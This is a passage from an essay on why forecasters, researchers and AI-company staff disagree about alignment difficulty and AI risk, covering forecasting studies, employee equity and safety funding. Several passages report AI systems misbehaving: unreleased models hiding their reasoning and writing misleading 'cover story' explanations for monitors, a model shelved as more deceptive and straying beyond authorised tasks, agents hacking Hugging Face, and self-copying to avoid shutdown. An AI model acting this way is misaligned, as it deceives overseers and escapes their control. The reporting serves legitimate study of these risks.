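The two camps agreed on more than their risk estimates for 2100 suggest. Both thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned). The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and widespread misery. The median was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned.

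Most of that agreement probably came from the longer period. The sceptics' median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100 was still 1%, compared with 32% for the concerned group. Both groups expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics around 2450 and the concerned group around 2045.

Rosenberg and colleagues name four main sources of the disagreement: how soon AI will far exceed people at everything, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Only the question about goals is closely related to how hard alignment is. A sceptic could think alignment is very hard and still expect humanity to survive the century, because they expect AI to develop slowly or think killing everyone would be difficult.

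The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Good news about alignment would therefore have reassured the concerned group more than the sceptics. One of the strongest shared cruxes was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would have narrowed a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points on average.

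The sceptics tended to distrust long theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their minds. There is now more evidence to show them, including the accounts Mills collected in 2026 of unreleased models that were difficult to contain. Asking the same 22 people again would be worthwhile. If the sceptics have not changed their views despite the kind of evidence they asked for, that would be a reason to suspect motivated reasoning. The same is true of any concerned participants who would have been reassured by a lack of such evidence but have not become more worried now that it has appeared.

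Each group also thought it would be highly informative if its own peers changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect peers they trust to respond to new information, not because they want to conform. Either way, a group will change its views slowly if its members all wait for one another to change first.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which analysed arguments from guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, similarly found that optimists and pessimists about AI disagree mainly about causes and predictions, not morals. Such disagreements should be easier to settle than moral ones if the relevant evidence becomes available.

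### Where superforecasters stop agreeing with Carlsmith

In 2023 Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had superforecasters review in detail Carlsmith's six-premise case for catastrophe by 2070. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith 2023) is his response to their reviews. The exercise was close to the experiment suggested by Trammell's model, because the reviewers had to give a probability for every premise, including those that came after one they doubted.

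*Superforecasting the premises* lists large gaps on the last three premises, each of which assumes the earlier ones are true.

| | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned systems seek power in high-impact ways | 65% | 25% |
| The problem grows until humanity loses control | 40% | 5% |
| Losing control amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six premises | 5% | 1% |

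The superforecasters mainly doubted that misaligned systems would do enormous damage, that people would fail to stop them, and that the result would be as bad as Carlsmith thinks. The premise about alignment difficulty comes just before these three, so the superforecasters' main objection was not that aligned systems would be easy to build.

The superforecasters' figures for the last three premises multiply to 0.5%, so their overall estimate of 1% is too high even if the first three premises are certain. This can happen when a group's answers to separate questions are combined, because the typical answers need not multiply to the typical total. But the mismatch shows that the 1% did not come from a careful calculation.

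When asked more directly, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together these imply a chance of at least 2.4%. The later deadline could explain the difference, or a list of premises may lead people to low estimates, as *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* argues. The review criticizes Carlsmith for asking how the world might fall into catastrophe instead of how it might reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

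Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk* reports that he had already raised his estimate from 5% to over 10%. So he and the superforecasters who reviewed his argument ended up at least as far apart as the 5% and 1% in the table suggest.

### AI researchers in conversation

The AI researchers Vael Gates interviewed in February and March 2022 were more receptive than superforecasters. Gates spoke to 97 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Ninety-two came from lists of people who had submitted papers to two large machine-learning conferences, and the other five came through personal recommendations. The researchers had to agree to be interviewed, but Gates had not picked them for an interest in safety, and only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

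Gates presented the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 researchers who responded, 55 said at some point that the argument was valid. Thirty of those 55 had never heard of AI alignment, and their agreement is some of the best evidence against the idea that only self-selected people find the case for worry plausible. Researchers who had heard of alignment were only a little more likely to agree.

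Those who disagreed often said that developers would solve alignment problems as part of their normal work, that testing would catch failures before release, or that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. Unlike most of the superforecasters' doubts, these objections are about how hard alignment is.

Five to six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of those followed up, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work, though none of that 15% had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview.

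A conversation of under an hour would rarely have this much effect on people's beliefs if those beliefs depended only on temperament. But participants were not asked which way their beliefs had changed, and no comparison group talked to Gates about something else. Some may also have said yes out of politeness. The coding leaned towards agreement, since a researcher who called the argument valid once and invalid later counted as agreeing. The person who did most of the coding also knew what the study was about.

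Academics and industry researchers were about equally sympathetic to the arguments, which again is no evidence that working for a company makes people dismissive. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic. But Gates and a colleague tested many such relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so some could be due to chance.

People can accept that alignment is a real and dangerous problem without expecting a catastrophe, as the 2023 survey of AI researchers also showed. Together with the superforecasters' review, the survey suggests that outsiders find the early steps of the argument fairly persuasive but resist the later ones. If so, self-selection probably explains more of the gap in p(doom) than of any gap in beliefs about how hard alignment is.

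*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured how attendees' estimates of AI risk changed at the Harvard event mentioned earlier, where a moderator put counterarguments to the speaker, Nate Soares, who also helped write the study. People who had previously heard only a little about AI risk raised their estimates by 12 percentage points on average, while those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

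Newcomers naturally had the most to learn from the talk. It is more puzzling that, before the talk, people who had read a lot about AI risk were no more worried than people who had read little. Selection could explain this, because someone who knows almost nothing about AI risk but comes to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is probably already worried. The study only measured people's views right after the talk, so it can't show whether the newcomers' worry lasted.

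### Forecasters who may have left

The tournament set off the online argument about incentives described earlier. One charge was that safety researchers' jobs and status depend on the danger being real. Some people replied that these researchers have skills employers want anyway, and that hardly anyone would choose the field to get rich. One of them thought it was more reasonable to suspect researchers of caring about status than about money.

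Some worried forecasters had probably already left to work on AI safety, but it would take a great many departures to explain the results. If one in ten of the superforecasters who might have taken part had left because they were worried, adding them back would move the group's median only to about the 56th percentile of those who stayed. If four-fifths of the 80 superforecasters were below the experts' median of 3%, 48 worried colleagues would have to have left to account for the superforecasters' median being 0.38% instead of 3%, which is over a third of the original group.

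Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, nonetheless gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, as a commenter on the tournament announcement pointed out. The two groups answered different questions, but a commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* thought the gap was large enough to suggest a real disagreement, and guessed that Samotsvety's members had thought longer about AI and knew more about the technology. They may also know more people who worry about AI, which would make them less neutral as a panel.

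A commenter on the adversarial collaboration argued that safety researchers had more reason to be biased than superforecasters did. If safety researchers are right, the commenter said, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising their estimate from 0.1% to 2%. The commenter also said that an argument's failure to persuade a group of clever people with good track records is very strong evidence against it.

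The asymmetry is plausible, though superforecasters might want to protect their reputation for not being taken in by dramatic stories. A more serious difficulty is that they earned their good records on a different kind of question. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters, the average question was open for 214 days. Another commenter suggested that the concerned side relies on long arguments because it has to explain why the future will differ from the past, while sceptics can point to history. That is a fair explanation for the length of the arguments, but long arguments about the future usually fail, regardless of why they are long.

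### Forecasts that have come due

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 of the 172 questions. The four on AI benchmarks and competitions turned out as follows.

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
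| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four outcomes were independent, their combined probability would be about 65 times as high under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four reflect the same rapid progress in language models, so a fair ratio could be closer to the two to four calculated from any single outcome.

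The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered topics like climate technology and nuclear weapons. As individuals, they did no better than simple rules that assumed nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The experts did better on AI, but this was partly offset by their forecasts on other topics. They were even more overoptimistic than the superforecasters about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they may have generally expected technology to advance quickly.

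The correlations between participants' short-term forecasting scores and their worry about existential risks were all close to zero. This weakens the case for trusting superforecasters' low estimates because of their records, and equally the case for trusting high estimates because the experts made better AI forecasts.

Superforecasters on a newer panel now expect AGI about as soon as the experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, defined as affordable AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Among those who answered assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will have changed society by 2040, superforecasters' ratings had risen by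 0.39 points in nine months and experts' by 0.20.

Expecting faster progress does not seem to have made superforecasters pessimistic. About 70% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of the experts. This is consistent with the adversarial collaboration, where sceptics who were 90% sure of powerful AI by 2100 still thought catastrophe very unlikely. The speed of AI progress matters for alignment mainly because it affects how much time researchers have. An error in forecasting it does not show whether their methods will work on systems more capable than people, and someone who foresaw the Olympiad result could still be badly wrong about that.

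Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback in this field is slow and that good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Questions about alignment would be better stand-ins than benchmark scores. Forecasters could predict, for instance, how often the next generation of models will deceive testers, or whether a method for supervising one model will still work on a stronger one. Optimists and pessimists could then be scored on the subject they disagree about, although a pessimist who expects alignment to fail only in systems far beyond today's might make the same predictions as an optimist until such systems exist.

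## Pay, hiring and dissent inside AI companies

The superforecasters had almost no financial stake in how hard alignment is, whereas many employees of AI companies have millions of dollars at stake, because a lab that had to stop training new models would lose much of its value.

### What the staff own

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. At that price its 5,300 or so employees held an estimated $232 billion of equity, an average of about $44 million each (Fore 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over*). The average overstates what most employees own, because early employees own far more than recent ones. About 600 early employees passed $100 million and up to 2,800 passed $10 million, according to estimates cited in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron 2026). Those estimates put the typical employee's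 stake at around $10 million. The seven co-founders had about $20 billion each.

OpenAI also pays heavily in stock, an average of $1.5 million per employee in 2025, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, owned no equity that year and earned a salary of $76,000 (Fortune, 2026). Altman has pursued powerful AI as eagerly as rivals who own billions of dollars in shares, so equity can't be lab leaders' only motive.

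To see the size of the conflict of interest, suppose an Anthropic researcher's discouraging test result delays a product and takes 1% off the share price. The average employee would lose $440,000, and the staff as a whole would lose $2.3 billion, including people the researcher works with.

Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and they can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Until then, they must keep at least 90% of their stock, whose value depends on the company continuing to do well. But wealth can also make people more outspoken. An employee with a $44 million stake could sell $4.4 million of it, before tax, on the first day, and someone with that much money can afford to resign over a disagreement.

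The company's reporting calendar determines when employees can next sell their shares, regardless of what happens in alignment research. Someone could therefore question the same employees about alignment shortly before and after that date. This would be closer to an experiment than any of the surveys of AI researchers.

### Shares promised to charity

Each of Anthropic's co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which could total over $100 billion. The company also raised the subject with junior staff early on. *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) covers October 2022 to May 2023 and is by Ivan Vendrov, who joined when the office held about forty people. He recalls a recruiter asking if he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity, and adding that all the co-founders had done so. He couldn't quite tell whether the job offer depended on his answer, and said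 yes.

According to an Anthropic employee who helps colleagues plan their donations, the company gives three dollars for every dollar donated by relatively early staff, on up to half their equity, and one dollar for every dollar donated by later staff, on up to a quarter. The table shows the amounts for someone who holds $10 million in shares and pledges as much as the company will match.

| | Early employee | Later employee |
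|---|---|---|
| Pledged by the employee | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| Added by Anthropic | $15 million | $2.5 million |
| Total for charity | $20 million | $5 million |
| Kept by the employee | $5 million | $7.5 million |

The pledge halves the early employee's personal stake but doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reports that the company recorded a non-cash expense related to this giving, which suggests that it pays its part in stock. If so, the employee now has $25 million that depends on the share price, up from $10 million, and most of it is for causes they care about. A generous person might find it harder than a selfish one to conclude that the company should stop, since stopping would take money from charity.

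### Limits on what staff may say

Vox reported in May 2024 that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, left without signing. After the report, OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them. Anthropic had put clauses against criticism in some severance agreements, and said the same year that it was removing them.

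Confidentiality agreements still limit what outsiders can learn. Vendrov says he focused on emotionally intense moments partly because sharing them didn't violate the spirit of the agreements he had signed. His readers therefore learn more about the mood of the office than about the research that worried him.

### A researcher who wrote down his views first

Joe Carlsmith, who devised the six-premise argument that AI could cause catastrophe, had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019. In November 2025 he left to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Before starting, he published a long account of his views and how the job might distort them.

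Carlsmith thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that AI would destroy humanity's entire future, and that no one, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He had spent much of the past year working out the most promising plan he could, which had made him more pessimistic. The plan depended on either luck or AI systems solving the problem, under severe commercial and political pressure. He believed he was substantially more worried about misalignment than a typical person at Anthropic.

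He expected his new colleagues to influence him, because the company might be an echo chamber and people absorb the views around them. He also worried that he would come to depend on a large salary, and that owning shares would make him reluctant to harm the company's commercial success. To limit these effects, he planned to keep talking to people with different views and to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or let the shares lose value. He did not rule out moving towards his colleagues' opinions, since he might learn something from them. Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only for what he wrote about his work there.

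Few lab employees have left such a detailed record, but it has limits as a baseline. "Double-digit" covers everything from 10% to 99%, so Carlsmith's estimate could fall from 40% to 15% and still match what he wrote. He also wrote it after accepting the job, and people in the lawsuit experiments were biased once they knew which side they were on. His earlier estimates, 5% in 2021 and over 10% in 2022, came before he accepted the job, but they weren't neutral either, because Open Philanthropy funded work on AI risk and employed him to examine the beliefs behind its funding.

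If Carlsmith becomes more optimistic at Anthropic, his reasons will be more informative than his new estimate of the risk. He wrote that success probably depends on AI systems doing good alignment research. If he lowers his estimate because they have done such research and outsiders can check it, equity will be a poor explanation for the change. Equity and the influence of colleagues will be better explanations if he lowers it without such progress.

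### The argument about his equity

A critic asked Carlsmith in the comments why he felt comfortable taking equity at all. The critic thought that a person judging whether an AI system is safe should not stand to lose huge sums by deciding it is unsafe.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He said equity could bias his judgement, or leave his judgement intact but give him a reason to act against it. The sum was large enough that he didn't want to turn it down casually, since it could let him donate, help his family, leave jobs or fund his own projects. He decided to accept the shares for the time being and perhaps give them up later. The discussion also touched on paying risk evaluators in cash.

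Another Anthropic employee was more confident and said that equity had very little effect on their decisions. They had argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and could not recall ever thinking about the value of their shares. They had found it easy to pledge half of their equity to charity, and said they would put more effort into reducing their taxes if they cared that much about its value. They thought social surroundings had a much larger effect on people's views, and that even the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco probably mattered ten times as much as equity.

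A commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so failing to notice a bias is poor evidence that it's absent. The employee conceded that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it.

The lawsuit studies support the commenter, because telling participants about the bias did not make them see it in themselves. The employee's remark about taxes is better evidence, because it concerns behaviour that others could in principle check. But someone can be careless about tax and still be too easily persuaded by an argument that favours their employer.

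The employee may well be right that colleagues matter more than money. Law students and debaters developed biases even though they had no financial stake in their side. But at a company where almost everyone owns shares, the two influences are hard to separate. A person who gave up all their equity would still hear every day from colleagues who had kept theirs, and might absorb any bias that owning equity had caused.

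The employee also argued that giving up the shares wouldn't remove the altruistic motive to see Anthropic succeed, because colleagues would be donating far more to similar causes. This is a good reason not to expect much from one person's sacrifice, but it also implies that the motive is widespread among staff who support those causes, including any who own few shares.

### Getting hired and gaining influence

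Anthropic tries to keep out people who are mainly interested in money. *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (Mills, 2026) reports that one applicant recalled being asked in the company's culture interview how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Other applicants remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. Two former employees said the question was not part of the process in their time, although posts on an anonymous workplace site suggest that candidates were asked it in 2025.

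If the interview works, it should select staff who can accept bad news about alignment. One person wrote that they had honestly said they wouldn't be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. But some candidates spend thousands of dollars on coaching, and the question is now public, so it may increasingly select people who know what to say. It may also put off people who doubt that Anthropic would ever make such a sacrifice. The remaining candidates would then be unusually willing to trust the company, regardless of how they feel about money.

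Hubinger leads an alignment team at Anthropic despite his publicly stated fears of extinction, so the common suspicion that labs keep pessimists away from power is not true of research posts there. Control of the company is a separate question. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares, the co-founders together have 50.1% of the votes on most questions put to shareholders. A trust whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who considers AI an extinction risk, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can jointly overrule the trust.

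The founders' position depends on their belief about how hard alignment is. Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, quotes the passage and puts Amodei's wealth at over $25 billion. By his own account, he would have to give up the work that made him rich and influential if he decided that alignment was out of reach. He could be right about alignment, but he has a very strong motive to believe it is achievable.

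Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company looks great to people who think alignment problems are difficult but within range of its methods, while people who think the problems go well beyond those methods see a grim outlook for everyone. The first view assumes the middling level of difficulty that, on the earlier arithmetic, would suit safety staff at a lab.

Vendrov recalls a lunch at Anthropic that suggests how such a belief might become normal in an office. Somebody remarked that everyone had joined because they were worried about existential risk. A teammate replied that some people had joined because the technology was cool. An awkward pause followed, apparently because being unworried was a little embarrassing there at the time.

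Vendrov also found it hard to trust his doubts about the company's approach. Within weeks of joining, he could not see how its alignment research would scale to stronger systems. But his colleagues were brilliant, the leaders responded well to criticism, and he knew from experience that he was too fond of grand theories, so he suppressed his doubts. By mid-December he felt that the company was not doing what mattered, but he found the case for its approach very persuasive and couldn't win any arguments against it. He concluded that he should work harder and find better arguments.

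Vendrov may have been wrong, in which case his colleagues were giving him good information. He was also writing from memory more than three years later, had been one junior employee at a company that has since changed enormously, and warns readers not to treat his account as a description of Anthropic. In another essay, *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Vendrov (2026) says a "fear-greed complex" had paralysed him there. This motive combined alarm about the technology with attraction to its rewards, unlike most motives described in this debate.

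Anthropic's leaders now have more formal ways of spreading their views. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report that Amodei leads the staff by writing essays and long memos and giving talks twice a month. These messages may make employees' beliefs more alike, but people probably also join because they already agree with him.

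The mix of recruits has changed too. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), most early employees came from the AI safety community, and people familiar with the company say it has at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. Even if the forty or so people in Vendrov's office had all stayed, they would make up less than 1% of the staff today. The average employee could therefore have become much less worried without any early employee changing their mind. This fits Samuel Marks's impression that senior staff are more concerned than other staff.

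### Departures

Some safety researchers who were worried have also left OpenAI. Jan Leike, who co-led its team on aligning superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety culture had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month. Steven Adler left later that year and now helps run an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies.

When researchers move between labs, the average opinion at each lab can change even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose two labs each have 100 safety researchers, and the average estimate of the chance of disaster is 20% at both. If 20 people who average 50% move from the first lab to the second, the first lab's average falls to 12.5% and the second's rises to 25%. Anthropic encourages this kind of sorting. Amodei says that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and he asks them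 to tell the companies they turned down why. Differences of opinion between labs are therefore weak evidence that working at a lab changes people's beliefs.

Some people who recently left AI companies did not work on safety. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models, joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team there, left around the end of August. Both resigned before the listing and presumably gave up any shares they had not yet earned.

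In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, a rare account of how someone's views changed after leaving, Zarkesh (2026) says he resigned partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better. He then spent three months talking to hundreds of people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. He was surprised by how much his perspective shifted, and he became more convinced of some of the reservations that had led him to leave.

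Perhaps the company had been distorting his judgement and the distortion wore off. But he had also begun having new conversations, many with critics of Anthropic, who could have influenced him just as his colleagues once did. Someone who has given up a lucrative job also has a reason to believe that leaving was right. His account is more about the company's effect on the world than the difficulty of alignment, so it provides little evidence about whether he had been too optimistic about the technical problem.

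Zarkesh explains how Anthropic changed without assuming greed. Employees who think their company is more responsible than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. He says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing ahead as desirable. This sequence could result from motivated reasoning or from a sound judgement that competitors had become faster or more reckless.

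Zarkesh also says that few people leave Anthropic. If he is right, the departure of dissenters cannot yet have changed the average opinion there much, and hiring matters far more.

### Alarm from people with shares

Many lab employees are worried about their employers' strongest models despite having a financial incentive to be reassuring, so money alone does not determine what they believe. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) describes employees' concerns about unreleased models. These concerns became public five days after Anthropic's shares started trading, while employees were still barred from selling most of their stock. Sources described models that hid their reasoning or wrote misleading "cover story" explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe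 the risks were.

This counts against the idea that equity stops people from recognizing bad news. But the evidence is limited because readers don't know how many of the sources own shares, and some of them work outside the two companies. Reporters also hear mostly from employees who are worried enough to contact them, or at least to answer, so two dozen alarmed people could come from a company where most staff are calm.

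Some employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have dissented under their own names by signing a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Carlsmith had not signed when he announced his move, mainly because he was unsure about the public support condition.

A company's actions can also go against its immediate interests. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model did not meet OpenAI's standards. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

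OpenAI's staff ran tests that could produce an unwelcome answer, got one, and acted on it. This may have cost the company little, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Releasing a deceptive model could have cost it more in lost customers and lawsuits. Even a company that cared only about profit would fix faults its customers would notice. The harder test would be a model that sold well and seemed to behave well, but that the company's alignment staff had reasons to distrust.

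### Whether alarm is advertising

Sceptics reply that such alarm is marketing for powerful products. Commenters on Carlsmith's announcement disagreed about whether owning shares makes employees' warnings more credible. One suggested that it does, since they have something to lose. Another thought this works only inside a company, where a speaker can tell colleagues that they all have the same stake. Outsiders can't easily tell what is good for the company, and many already assume that warnings about extinction are marketing.

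The advertising theory is more plausible for some warnings than for others. Customers who hear that a model is good enough at hacking to need restricted access learn that it is powerful, but if they hear that it deceives its users or that its makers cannot control it, they have a reason to buy something else. The complaints about executives are even harder to explain as marketing.

Anthropic's prospectus is another test of whether AI companies use alarm as advertising, because investors are the people such advertising would most need to impress. Nolan reports that the prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Mowshowitz found that it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". If the company had thought alarm would raise its share price, it could have included more.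 Mowshowitz would like labs to say much more about extinction, so he may be quick to call a passage evasive, and lawyers strongly influence how prospectuses are worded. Even so, the company seems to have expected investors to prefer calm.

Expressing alarm about AI can benefit a lab even if it doesn't impress customers or investors. Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Amodei has written in favour of pacing frontier AI development. A leading lab loses much less from a slowdown that also binds its rivals than from stopping alone, and it might even keep its lead for longer. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not do most of this pacing by itself. Executives who support shared limits may be sincerely afraid, but this support requires less sacrifice from them than stopping alone would.

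Sacrifices can also turn out to be profitable. Anthropic lost government contracts after refusing to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology. Its Claude app then reached the top of the US app store charts, as Mills notes, so it is unclear whether the refusal raised or lowered the company's revenue. How well a sacrifice demonstrates sincerity depends on what the company expected to lose when it made the decision, which is usually hard for outsiders to discover.

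### Disagreement within one lab

Leike and Hubinger are senior alignment researchers at Anthropic, but Leike thinks the problem looks increasingly solvable and Hubinger doubts the company is on track to solve it. In September 2026 Hubinger wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". He wrote this while sharing an essay by Amodei about slowing down, so he wasn't defying his employer.

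Leike and Hubinger may disagree less than these statements suggest, since a solvable problem can still go unsolved. But they still differ in outlook, even though both work at Anthropic. Their incentives are presumably similar, so money can't explain much of the difference. Their histories explain it better. Leike was already optimistic in 2022, when he worked at OpenAI, and Hubinger came to Anthropic from the much more pessimistic Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

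However, disagreement among colleagues can't rule out a bias they all share. If owning equity had lowered everyone's estimate of the danger by ten percentage points, the gap between Leike and Hubinger would be the same. Both also hold views compatible with staying at Anthropic, since neither says that alignment is trivial or hopeless. The employees who want training to stop altogether have mostly spoken anonymously, so any comparison of named researchers leaves them out.

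Anthropic could add a question about alignment difficulty to its staff survey and compare answers by joining date, access to unreleased models and size of shareholding.

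## Funding, status and changes of camp among safety groups and advocates

Nonprofit safety researchers and campaigners rarely own shares in a lab, but they also have a stake in how hard people think alignment is. Their organisations would struggle to raise money if donors decided alignment was easy, and well-known advocates of caution would lose standing.

### One main funder

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. It committed $168 million to AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution,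 a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

Benjamin Todd of the career advice group 80,000 Hours estimated in early 2025 that Good Ventures supplied over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and that many organisations got about 80% of their budgets from it. A Coefficient grantmaker thinks that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. At Coefficient, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and the organisation approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. If the people who evaluate grants share a mistaken belief about alignment, researchers who disagree with it could have trouble getting funding.

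Lab staff may soon become the other main source of money. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, on top of what its founders have promised. If the company is worth $1 trillion, that pledge is worth $50 billion, about 50 times what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year. Much of it may go to other causes, though. Coefficient says it is expanding the field partly so that organisations will be ready to use a large increase in donations.

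Safety groups also depend on attention and the respect of their peers. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, was one of two main groups OpenAI called in after AI agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). An incident like that makes people who warned of it look wise. Some press coverage of AI safety has the same funders as the research. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, an AI publication that discloses the connection and whose articles are among the best sources on safety funding.

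### Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) gave the best-known version of the charge that alarm about AI is self-serving. The essay borrows an idea from economists about Prohibition in the United States. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely thought alcohol was destroying society, while bootleggers profited from it by selling alcohol illegally. Andreessen argues that the Baptists of AI sincerely fear extinction, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from regulations that shut out start-ups and open-source competitors. He expects the bootleggers to get what they want, as he thinks the big banks did after the 2008 financial crisis.

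Andreessen also argues that anyone who receives a salary or grant to spread panic about AI is probably a bootlegger, and that AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers". Apart from pay, he suggests that people who build AI and then warn about it may be boasting about how important their work is, and he likens some of the groups most afraid of AI to California's cults.

The original argument is stronger than the extension. Companies can exploit other people's sincere fears to get regulations that suit them, but this doesn't show that the fears are mistaken. Andreessen himself says that bootleggers can use Baptists who are right, and that critics must answer the arguments as well as question the motives. The extension would discredit almost anybody who studies a danger full-time, since most of them need a salary. It also covers people who aren't especially alarmed. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar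 who annotated the essay, followed one of the links Andreessen gave as an example of paid attacks on AI and found Stanford researchers reporting many benefits along with some causes for concern.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made a narrower accusation in October 2025. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting regulators to serve a company's interests instead of the public's. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. His accusation is mainly about what the company says and why, and its staff could fully believe their warnings and still profit from the resulting laws.

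Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Dario Amodei also rejected the accusation and that LinkedIn co-founder Hoffman defended the company.

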